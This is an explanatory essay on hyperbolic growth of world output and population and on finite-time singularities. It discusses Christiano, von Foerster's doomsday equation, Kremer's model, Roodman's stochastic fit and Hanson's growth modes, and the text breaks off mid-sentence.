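# Hyperbolic growth of world output and the finite-time singularity

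## Christiano's argument and the equation behind it

In 2019 the world produced about $74 trillion of goods and services, in 1990 dollars, twice as much as in 2000. The first doublings after the invention of farming surely took millennia. These figures come from *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It covers gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, or four million people living on $400 a year each. Numbers that old are rough guesses, but no plausible error in them could make ancient growth look like modern growth, because a thousand years at 3% a year would multiply output nearly seven trillion times.

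World output has tended to double faster as it got larger. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth. It differs from exponential growth, in which the doubling time is fixed, as with money at a fixed rate of interest. If a hyperbolic curve is extended forward, it reaches infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed this pattern in a short blog post, "Hyperbolic growth", in October 2017. Three years later, in the comments under Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), an essay that disputes the historical evidence, he quoted a "short post" of his own. He didn't name the post, but it was most likely the one from 2017. In it he wrote that growth had been slowing for forty years, which is a long time, but that over the broad sweep of history "the smart money is on acceleration eventually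 continuing".

Christiano argues that growth has accelerated enormously over the long run and that the recent slowdown is brief by comparison, so the best single guess is that acceleration will resume at some point.

How brief the slowdown looks depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. Forty years is a third of one percent of the time since 10,000 BCE, but output has doubled only about fifteen times in that period, and roughly two of those doublings fall within the forty years. Christiano prefers to count in doublings. In the 2020 comments he proposed giving acceleration a significant chance during each doubling, and he accepted that stagnation deserves a higher probability now, after decades of it. Measured this way, the slowdown is real evidence against a quick return to acceleration, though two doublings out of fifteen are not enough to overturn the pattern.

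In 2020 Christiano defended the conclusion only as "something like the modal guess", meaning the single most likely outcome, and agreed that any specific outcome is still not very likely. He conceded that the post was imprecise and attributed this to its length. He also thought the bet was equally sound if history consisted of a few sudden revolutions rather than one smooth curve, since growth has sped up before on either view.

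None of this implies that a singularity is due in, say, 2050. That claim would require a particular curve, a good estimate of its parameters, and a world that stays on it. On whether historical extrapolation supports expecting a takeoff soon, Christiano's answer was "maybe, maybe not". This is consistent with his statement about "the smart money", which concerned whether growth will ever accelerate again, not whether it will do so in the near future. He still considered "maybe, maybe not" a large change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. It led him to mostly dismiss the argument that this century can't be the most important one because most centuries aren't, and to look instead at what is happening in technology.

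### Why growth might depend on size

If a civilisation has unused energy all around it and its technology never changes, physical expansion by itself gives exponential growth. Its people and machines make more people and machines, so a civilisation twice as large adds twice as much each year, and the percentage growth rate stays the same.

If the expansion also improves technology, perhaps because more people and machines try out more ideas, each unit of the civilisation produces more than before, and the growth rate rises with size. The more slowly the returns to new technology diminish, the more the growth rate rises. Sufficiently good returns can produce the same kind of curve even without physical expansion.

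The long record of accelerating growth supports this argument, which would otherwise be only a plausible guess about how civilisations grow. The argument also depends on greater output leading to faster invention, which could stop happening.

### The equation

Write Y for world output and g for its growth rate. The simplest equation that covers both kinds of growth is

g = sY^B

where s is a constant that sets the overall pace and B is the growth exponent, the power of output to which the growth rate is proportional. If B is 0, size drops out and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Roodman, whose estimate for the period since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55, pointed out under Garfinkel's essay that B does not have to be anywhere near 1 to give a singularity. Any value above 0 will do.

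To see why, start from the fact that the growth rate is the yearly increase in output divided by output. The equation then becomes

dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

The extra power B is the contribution of improving technology in the story above. Dividing both sides by Y^(1+B) and integrating from a starting output Y0 gives

Y^(−B) = Y0^(−B) − sBt

or, solved for output,

Y(t) = (Y0^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

The first of these two forms is the easier one to think about. As output rises, Y^(−B) falls, and it falls in a straight line. A straight line heading down reaches zero at some definite time, and Y^(−B) can only be zero if Y is infinite. Setting the right-hand side to zero, and using the fact that today's growth rate is sY0^B, gives the time left:

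time to the singularity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

If B = 0.55 and output initially grows at 3% a year, the singularity is 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, away. The first doubling takes about 19 years, and each later one takes 2^(−0.55), or about 0.68, times as long as the one before. The table compares this with exponential growth that stays at 3%.

| Doubling | Years it takes, B = 0.55 | Years elapsed, B = 0.55 | Growth rate at that moment | Years elapsed, exponential |
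|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 19.2 | 19.2 | 4.4% | 23.1 |
| 2nd | 13.1 | 32.3 | 6.4% | 46.2 |
| 3rd | 9.0 | 41.3 | 9.4% | 69.3 |
| 4th | 6.1 | 47.4 | 13.8% | 92.4 |
| 5th | 4.2 | 51.6 | 20.2% | 115.5 |
| 10th | 0.6 | 59.3 | 136% | 231.0 |

The doubling times shrink from 19.2 years to 13.1, then 9.0, and so on, and their sum never exceeds 60.6 years, however many are added. The "infinity" means only that infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Over the same period, the exponential economy grows about sixfold.

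The two economies are hard to tell apart for the first decade or two, which is one reason it is difficult to determine from a few decades of data which kind of growth is occurring. The hyperbolic economy completes its fifth doubling more than sixty years before the other.

A simpler case appears in Scott Alexander's *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* (2019), an essay that grew out of a conversation with Christiano. In this example, the population is 100 million in the year 1, the first doubling takes a thousand years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, as happens when B = 1. The population reaches 200 million in 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750, and infinity around 2000.

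Roodman quotes the economist Robert Solow on the difference between the two kinds of growth. Solow said it is one thing to say that a quantity will eventually pass any bound, and another to say that it "will exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

The singularity date is very sensitive to B and the growth rate. With growth still at 3%, the singularity is 33 years away if B = 1 and 333 years away if B = 0.1. With growth of 2% and B = 0.55, it is 91 years away. Someone could therefore be quite sure that B is positive and still have almost no idea when the singularity would occur. This is the main reason to distinguish Christiano's bet from any forecast that names a year.

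### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

One such forecast can already be checked against what happened. In November 1960, the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They had fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population rather than to output.

Students of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans might be an exception because they communicate. A larger population could form a stronger coalition against the hazards of nature, in which case its growth rate would rise with its size. They let the growth rate vary with some power of population and estimated that power from two dozen historical population estimates going back to the time of Christ. Their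 result corresponds to a B of 1.01, which means the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people. The fitted curve typically differed from the data by about 7%.

The fitted singularity fell at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of the 13th was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

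The article was persuasive partly because much older population data would have pointed to roughly the same date. According to the article, Charlemagne would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the population evidence available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

When B is close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time remaining before the singularity. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026.*, applies this to population, which was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. If population had kept following the curve, the doubling time would have shrunk to five years by 2016 and to half a year by late 2025.

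The 1960 formula predicted world population well for three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says population began to fall behind the forecast in about 1993. The formula gives about 96 billion people for the start of 2025, but on 13 November 2026 the world had a little over 8 billion, up from roughly 3 billion when the 1960 article came out. People had chosen to have fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says von Foerster didn't allow for.

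That seems a little harsh. The article ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady, and its authors estimated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. MacEachern notes that the birth rate today is slightly less than half what it was then. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected social, biological or ecological limits to prevent it. On that reading, the authors presented the infinite population as proof that something had to change, and the birth rate has since fallen.

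A more recent fit shows that matching past data well does little to guarantee the predicted date. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Growth began as a very slow exponential and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extrapolating the hyperbolic growth gives a singularity in 2030, which is close to the 1960 prediction and no more likely to be right.

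### What a singularity in an equation means

No population or economy can be infinite, so an equation with a finite-time singularity must stop describing its subject before the singularity date. 1 / (B × growth rate) is best read as an upper limit on how long the curve can stay accurate. In the worked example, the economy must leave its path within 61 years, but the mathematics doesn't determine what will cause this or how early it will happen. The population curve gradually stopped fitting when half of its time still remained.

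The von Foerster formula summarizes two thousand years of population growth well, but it also fails when extended far into the past. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Von Foerster and his coauthors noticed this and remarked that the assumption of people who can communicate loses its meaning that far back.

Roodman compares the equation to Newton's, which work well until speeds approach that of light and a neglected factor begins to matter. He suggests several neglected factors that might matter for output. One is that inventions take time to spread, whereas the equation lets every improvement feed back at once. With realistic delays, growth proceeds in a finite number of steps, so output could become enormous but never infinite. Another is natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that production depletes, the simulated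 economy took off and then crashed.

So quite different futures fit the same curve up to the point where it fails. Output growth might level off at 3% or 4% a year. Output might also follow the curve most of the way without ever becoming infinite. In the worked example, growth passes 30% a year about six years before the singularity, when output is already some 66 times its starting level. World population left its curve early, with growth peaking at 2.1% a year in 1968 and halving since. Output growth has also slowed, though by less. *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, finds that output fell well behind its accelerating trend during the 20th century and that the acceleration reversed over the last fifty years.

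## The feedback between people and ideas, and why it stopped

The growth equation describes acceleration but doesn't explain it. The best-known explanation, from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), depends on a difference between ideas and most other goods. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number of farmers can use the idea of ploughing at once. Economists call ideas "non-rival" for this reason. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a hundred million use it. So if each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population ten times as large produces ten times as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them.

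For most of history, better technology increased the population rather than long-run income per person. A better crop allowed a village to feed more children, and the population grew until income per person was back near subsistence. Economists call this a Malthusian economy, after Thomas Malthus. The larger population then invented things faster, and those inventions supported further population growth.

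The model applies to the world as a whole, or to regions that have no contact with each other. It doesn't imply that populous countries should be rich. Kremer notes that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but can use technology invented anywhere.

### Deriving the hyperbola

Write P for population, A for the level of technology, and m for land's share of output, meaning the fraction that goes to landowners. The amount of land is fixed, so it can be set to 1. Output is then

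Y = A × P^(1−m)

Doubling the number of people on the same land less than doubles output. Income per person is Y/P, or A × P^(−m), which falls as the land fills up and rises as technology improves. In a Malthusian economy it stays at subsistence, so P^m has to rise in step with A. In terms of growth rates,

growth rate of P = (growth rate of A) / m

If land's share is one third, a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3% more people.

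Kremer's simplest version assumes that technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people who might improve it, so the growth rate of A is aP, where a measures how inventive each person is. Substituting this into the line above gives

growth rate of P = (a/m) × P

The population growth rate is proportional to population. Since income per person is fixed, output is population times a constant, so the growth rate of output is proportional to output, and B = 1.

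The weak point is the assumption that each person adds the same percentage to technology however advanced it already is. The economist Charles Jones objected that this was arbitrary and that it didn't fit the decades after the Second World War, when productivity growth was flat or falling. Kremer therefore also worked with a more general equation that Jones had proposed:

new technology per year = aP^b × A^c

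Here b is 1 if twice as many people invent twice as much, less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work, and more than 1 if they stimulate each other. The exponent c, which is 1 in the simple model, describes how existing technology affects further invention. If c = 0, each person adds a fixed absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage as technology improves. If c is negative, even the absolute amount shrinks.

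Dividing by A gives technology's growth rate, aP^b × A^(c−1). Since A rises in step with P^m, the last factor is proportional to P^(−m(1−c)), and so

B = b − (1 − c)m

Growth accelerates whenever b is greater than (1 − c)m. The table shows B for b = 1.

| c | B if land's share is 1/3 | B if land's share is 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| −2.1 | −0.03 | 0.69 |

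Growth can therefore keep accelerating even if ideas get much harder to find, because each improvement also adds people who can look for the next one. The smaller land's share is, the more people each improvement adds. Kremer considered one third a generous estimate of that share, since landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies do some work that needs little land. A figure like one tenth makes sense if the model also includes capital, such as tools and buildings.

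The value of −2.1 comes from American data on research effort and productivity in the 20th century. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) calculates that with this value Kremer's model accelerates only if land's share is below about a third, which Davidson finds plausible. Garfinkel was more doubtful, finding in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that with more recent data for a key parameter, the model may not predict hyperbolic growth at all. But the modern figure may be too pessimistic for ancient farmers. Jones later used ten thousand years of population and income data to estimate c at 0.5, which would put B at 0.83 with a land share of one third.

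The loop can also speed growth up without producing a singularity. In a model by the demographer Ronald Lee, which Davidson also analyses, technology's growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of population. If population keeps up with technology, the logarithm of population grows exponentially. Population then grows extremely fast, but it does not reach infinity in finite time.

### The population record and the regions cut off by the sea

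Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from a million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. Population grew about 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people. The fitted line passes almost exactly through the origin, as B = 1 requires, and accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The slope is nearly the same, 0.54, using only the data after 200 BC. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, the line accounted for 62% of the variation. When he let the exponent vary, his estimates of B ran from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960.

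That fit depends heavily on recent centuries, and the ancient population figures are rough. More fundamentally, the regression can't show that people were the cause. If technology's growth depended only on its existing level, with b = 0 and c = 4, and land's share were one third, B would also equal 1. Kremer rejects this alternative because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, which should have made its growth rate eight times as high, and no such increase occurred. He concedes that c could have been about 4 until recently and then dropped, but finds this implausible.

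Separate populations of different sizes provide a better test. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted and the rising sea flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If people produce technology, the largest region should have advanced fastest. These are Kremer's figures for about 1500, when European voyages were ending their separation.

| Region | Land area (km²) | Population | People per km² |
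|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | none | 0 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians, by Kremer's account, lacked even Australian technologies such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. If size had nothing to do with technology, the four regions still inhabited would fall into this order one time in 24, and all five one time in 120.

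Those odds make luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out others, because large landmasses differ from small ones in more than population. Davidson points out that Eurasia seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which alone might explain its earlier farming. The regions' order by population density is also less clear than their order by technology, since the range for Tasmania extends well above the figure for Australia. Kremer attributes this to the deserts that cover more than half of Australia. When he calibrated the simple model to match the Old World, it predicted about 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of his estimate of the real figure. We can infer from five cases that size and technology probably went together, but we can't determine which feature of a large region mattered or learn much about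 B.

Studies with more cases have produced mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compared 40 small-scale groups and found that larger groups had more kinds of tools for getting food, and that their tools were more complex. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts. *Expanding the causal menu* describes the case made by critics of the population theory, who think danger matters more because people make more specialised and reliable tools where a failed hunt can be fatal.

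*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which successive participants built paper planes after learning from earlier participants. The planes improved when each person learned from one predecessor, but not when each learned from two or four, possibly because there was too much to remember. The article also cites a review that disputes the story of Tasmanian decline. Tasmanians did lose simple bone tools, but they kept making more complex things, including clothes and canoes. This weakens one of Kremer's five cases. The experiment matters less to Kremer's argument, which is about how many people are inventing, not how many examples each of them studies.

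Garfinkel thinks the model probably overstates how much premodern growth came from innovation rather than from clearing land, spreading existing crops and animals, and accumulating farm capital. If he is right, the feedback loop could be real and still explain only part of the acceleration.

### From more people to richer people

The simple model lets population adjust to technology instantly. But people can only have children so fast, so if technology keeps accelerating, its growth eventually outpaces population growth and income per person starts to rise. Kremer's full model adds that population growth rises with income among the poor but falls with it among the better off. When wages are higher, parents give up more income to spend time raising children, and they put more into educating each child. Accelerating technology therefore ends the feedback by making people rich enough that they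 choose to have fewer children.

This is the demographic transition, and it is why world population growth peaked in the 1960s and then fell. The transition came much earlier in rich countries, where Davidson dates the fall in birth rates to about 1880. After that, more output meant richer and better educated people rather than more of them. The two dates fit the economic record fairly well, since models that keep the feedback loop begin to overpredict income growth in the leading economies from about 1900 and growth in gross world product from about 1960.

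Scott Alexander made the later date famous in his essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, which he labelled very speculative. He plotted the doubling time of the world economy and found that it fell along an almost straight line that would have reached zero in the early 21st century, but it stopped falling around 1960.

Alexander, following Christiano, argues that total output stayed on its earlier trend even through the Industrial Revolution. Technology had begun to improve faster than the population could grow, so the gains went into income per person instead. Machines made up for some of the missing population growth, because a tractor does the work of many farmhands. But "tractors can't invent things", so the growth rate stopped rising. In Alexander's account, more money used to mean more food, more people and therefore more inventors, but now it mostly means sending more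 people to college, which doesn't reliably produce more researchers.

The graph is weaker evidence than it looks. Its horizontal axis measures years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the most recent points. A commenter under *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* replaced 2020 with 2050 or 2100 and found that a straight line then passed almost through those points. Alexander replied with a version by Christiano that uses the size of the economy instead of the date and shows the same pattern. The explanation doesn't depend on the year 1960.

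### Why growth held steady instead of rising more slowly

Breaking the loop isn't enough to explain flat growth. World population has more than doubled since 1960. If c were 1, technology should now be improving more than twice as fast as it was then. It isn't, so ideas must also have become harder to find, as they do when c is below 1.

Suppose population grows at a steady rate n, whatever happens to output. Technology's growth rate, aP^b × A^(c−1), stays constant only if the growing number of people exactly offsets the growing difficulty, which happens when

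growth rate of technology = bn / (1 − c)

If technology grows faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than population, and technology growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, its growth speeds up. Kremer shows that b = 6/5 and c = 2/5 would fit both eras. These values give technology growth of 2% a year when population grows at 1% a year, and B = 1 in a Malthusian economy with a land share of one third.

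This is essentially Davidson's explanation of why income per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900. The number of researchers has grown exponentially, but each further 1% improvement has taken more research than the last. He thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth is the ultimate source of this steady growth. That is a weak basis for expecting 2% growth to continue, because the formula's growth rate falls to zero if n does, and the UN expects population growth to slow greatly this century. Davidson still gives about a 25% chance that 2% growth lasts until 2100, since there may be a mechanism that economists haven't identified.

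Davidson thinks that ideas getting harder to find could not have ended the acceleration without falling birth rates. He finds that, for values of c from 0.5 to about −2, the models accelerate if more output leads to more people and settle into exponential growth if it doesn't. The table of B values supports him when land's share is small. When it is one third, the lower end of his range is close to the point where acceleration fails even if more output still leads to more people, so his conclusion is less secure than he suggests.

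Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, questions whether growth has been exponential. He studied total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital and is the closest measure of A in the data. If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 each year since, a constant amount instead of a constant percentage. The growth rate was therefore about 2.5% at first, half that after 40 years and about 1% after 60. If the growth equation is applied to productivity instead of output, B is −1.

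To test this, Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the years 1947–1983 and used each to predict 1984–2019. Both fitted the early data well, but the straight line predicted the later data much better. Across 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the linear model's. Under the linear model, output per person still rises by larger and larger amounts, because businesses add capital as productivity rises, but its percentage growth rate drifts towards zero. Even a forecast of steady 2% growth would then be too high in the long run.

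However, the yearly increments have occasionally become larger. Philippon finds such breaks in Britain between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830, and in the United States around 1930, after the large-scale adoption of electricity. In his account, these breaks produce most of the historical acceleration. A straight line is a good forecast until the next break, but the model doesn't predict when that break will happen.

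### A pause or the end

Roodman, in a post for Open Philanthropy, noted that other slowdowns in history each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. Some earlier interruptions, such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, were disasters that killed enormous numbers of people, but the survivors still had more children when they had more food, so the feedback loop could resume. Kremer says that the recent shortfall in population growth is different because it comes from higher incomes; further income growth won't reverse it.

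If Kremer's loop was the main cause of acceleration, growth would not speed up again on its own. Something other than population growth would have to turn output into inventors, and Alexander's candidate is AI. The earlier doublings in Christiano's count took place while more output meant more people, and the two slow ones mostly did not. Neither group is therefore a fair sample of what would happen if the link between output and people were restored. If acceleration came from rare breakthroughs like electricity, another one could speed growth up without any change in that link. Whether the slowdown is a pause or the end of the mechanism depends partly on which explanation of past acceleration is right.

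## How well the curve fits the historical record

Knowing how regular the acceleration was makes it easier to judge whether it has ended or only paused. Its regularity has to be judged from estimates of world output thousands of years ago, when nobody was measuring it. Researchers make these estimates by multiplying a guess at how many people were alive by a guess at how much each of them produced.

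### Where the numbers come from

For population before 1500, Kremer and Roodman both rely mainly on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Historians can estimate population from Roman and Chinese censuses and from how many people a given kind of farming can feed, but they have little evidence for most places and dates. In a passage that Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones admit that their early figures are hypothetical but say they seldom made up numbers without any basis.

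Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but their authors copied and adjusted each other's figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. A database built for climate modelling gives error ranges of ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

The income figures are even less reliable. In 1998 the economist Brad DeLong published the first series for world output going back a million years. He found that between the early 19th century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He estimated ancient incomes by applying this relationship to ancient population growth. Output is population times income per person, so any error in the population figures affects both factors.

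Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, rejects that method because the relationship comes from a period when the world was leaving the Malthusian economy. He sets income at $400 a year in 10,000 BCE, uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates from 1 CE onwards, and fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. But in his series, income per person falls slightly in the century of the Black Death, when European survivors probably became richer. The two methods also disagree about whether average income rose or fell between 1 and 1000 CE. These problems matter less for estimates of total output, because incomes varied so little before 1800 that early output depends mostly on population.

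The doubling times below follow from Roodman's figures.

| Period | Growth in world output | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.3-fold | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 39-fold | 950 years |
| 1–1000 CE | 1.5-fold | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 2.3-fold | 420 years |
| 1500–1700 | 1.4-fold | 370 years |
| 1700–1820 | 1.9-fold | 130 years |
| 1820–1913 | 3.7-fold | 49 years |
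| 1913–1960 | 3.0-fold | 29 years |
| 1960–1990 | 3.2-fold | 18 years |
| 1990–2019 | 2.7-fold | 20 years |

Growth accelerated over the period as a whole, but not steadily. Output grew more slowly in the first millennium CE than in the five thousand years before it, and doubling times began to shorten consistently only around 1000 CE.

### A growth equation with random shocks

The usual way to fit a curve is to draw it through the data and treat each point's distance from it as a separate error. History doesn't work like that. If a plague kills a third of the population, the economy has to grow from a lower level afterwards, and everything that follows comes later. Roodman therefore put the shocks inside the growth equation:

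dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the hyperbolic growth from the original equation. The second allows for steady losses, as tools wear out and people forget what they knew. In the last term, dW is a random shock at each instant and σ sets the shocks' typical size. Each shock changes Y, which determines later growth, so a shock in one century affects every century after it.

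Roodman chose the square root partly because it makes Y^(−B) follow an equation that finance researchers had already solved. This let him calculate how probable each observation was given the one before. He then looked for the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the whole record most probable.

Simulated histories that start from the world of 10,000 BCE vary widely by chance. One of twenty reaches infinite output by 3000 BCE, and others still haven't by 5000 CE. The actual record stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

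Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and a statistical test firmly rejects exponential growth over the whole period. Starting from output in 2019, the median date for the singularity is 2047, and the 95% range extends 16 years either side. On a smooth path to that date, growth would pass 30% a year in about 2041. The probability that the singularity never comes is about 1 in 10^69 if the equation is right, so this figure is almost useless as an estimate of the real-world probability.

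There are good reasons to doubt the equation. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, a two-sided p-value of about 0.1. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the fit for each date included all the earlier data. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been lower than the model predicted. If the model were right, high and low values would be mixed at random, but they come in runs. The 19th century and recent decades both look like breaks from the earlier pattern.

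The recent shortfall has a large effect on the forecast. Using data only up to 2000, Roodman gets a median singularity date of 2031. Using data up to 2019, he gets 2047, so the forecast singularity was only about three years closer in 2019 than it had been in 2000.

Philippon's linear model of productivity also makes the slowdown harder to dismiss as bad luck. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that the data favour the linear model even when it starts with a low prior probability, and that professional forecasts are consistent with it. These findings don't directly refute Roodman's model, which describes total output rather than productivity.

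Roodman puts less weight on the date of the singularity than on what it implies about stability. Standard growth models produce steady growth because economists assume that population and technology grow at fixed rates for reasons outside the model. When Roodman made every input depend on output, economies almost always exploded or decayed instead of growing steadily. In one pair of simulations, the starting stocks of technology, capital and skills differed by about 0.3%. The economy with the larger stocks took off around 1800, and the other never did.

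He concludes that the world economy may be much less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse, for instance by using up natural resources, as easily as it could explode. This claim is more cautious than a forecast of a singularity in 2047, but it still depends on the feedback from output to inputs. In the same family of models, steady growth is possible again if an important input stops responding to output, as population largely has since the demographic transition.

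### How far the singularity date moves

Roodman's estimate is fairly robust to errors in the ancient data. Cutting the oldest output figures by nearly two thirds, and later ones by less, moves the median date of the singularity only from 2047 to 2050. Using annual instead of ten-year figures after 1950 moves it to 2073. Applying the model to population instead of output moves it to 2175, because population growth has slowed sharply.

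AI Impacts fitted DeLong's output series and found a B of roughly 0.5 to 0.75. When it extrapolated from separate periods of history, the singularity dates differed by centuries. Extrapolating growth between 500 and 1000 CE gives a date of about 2100, while extrapolating growth between 1300 and 1950 gives a date in the late 20th century.

The geophysicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) found a much narrower range of dates in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They fitted a simple hyperbolic curve to world population from the year 0 to 1998, which gave a singularity in 2078. Adding oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches cut the typical error by about three quarters. The best fit then gave 2056, and a second solution gave 2079. They also refitted the new formula with a few data points added or removed at either end. Seven of the eight versions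 gave dates within 2052 ± 10. They excluded the eighth, which used data only up to 1970 and gave a date outside that range.

| Data and method | Singularity date |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts, output from 0 to 500 CE | between 1700 and 2000 |
| AI Impacts, output from 500 to 1000 CE | about 2100 |
| AI Impacts, output from 1300 to 1950 | late 20th century |
| Johansen and Sornette, population, simple curve | 2078 |
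| Johansen and Sornette, population, with oscillations | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman, output up to 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, output up to 2019 | 2047 ± 16 |
| Roodman, population up to 2019 | 2175 |

The ±10 years therefore describes how much the date moves when the formula stays the same and a few data points change. It doesn't include uncertainty about the formula, which has seven adjustable parameters. Adding the oscillations to the formula moved the date by 22 years. Johansen and Sornette also interpret the fall in population growth since 1970 as a sign that the world has entered the transition around the singularity. That is possible, but if accelerating and slowing growth both support the theory, it is hard to see what population data could contradict it.

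### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

The runs in Roodman's errors suggest that growth may speed up in occasional jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) had already built a model of this kind. It describes growth as a sequence of modes, each with a constant growth rate. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy and changes overall growth only once it has become large.

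| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it becomes the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In Hanson's model, world output grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. The model's average error is 1.7%, against 10% for the best simple hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the hyperbola, because Hanson's model has eight adjustable numbers and Roodman's has four, one of which only describes the size of the shocks.

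The doubling time of 6.3 years looks strange because the world economy has never doubled that fast. Hanson's explanation is that the change from farming to industry is very gradual and was only about half complete in 2020. But his figures imply growth of about 5.5% a year by then, whereas actual growth in the 2010s was about 3.5%. Part of the gap may come from DeLong's series, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year after 1800 for improvements in the quality of goods. Even so, the recent slowdown is a problem for both Hanson's model and the smooth curve.

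Hanson guessed that the next growth mode would be faster than the last by about the same factor as in earlier changes of mode, so world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That range is misleadingly precise, since it is based on only three earlier changes, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human economy. An alternative version with four modes of economic growth gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years. The timing is even less certain. Hanson's estimates for the arrival of the next mode are 1976, 1996, 2067, 2075 and 2120, depending on how he measures the length of earlier modes.

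### The evidence before the Industrial Revolution

Garfinkel's criticism in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* applies to both kinds of extrapolation. He accepts that growth rose sharply in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book. If those figures are little more than one person's guess, a good fit to them is weak evidence for hyperbolic growth.

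Garfinkel also estimated B on the assumption that the data were reliable. Using population figures up to 1700, he got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes 0, so the data don't rule out exponential growth before the Industrial Revolution.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly arguing against B = 1, which a singularity doesn't require. Garfinkel's range for B excludes Kremer's value of 1 but comes close to Roodman's 0.55. It also includes 0, so the reply shows only that the early data are too weak to settle whether growth was accelerating.

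Christiano thought a regression was the wrong test because growth over short periods is so noisy. He preferred to compare growth over very long ones. Output grew about fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have increased by

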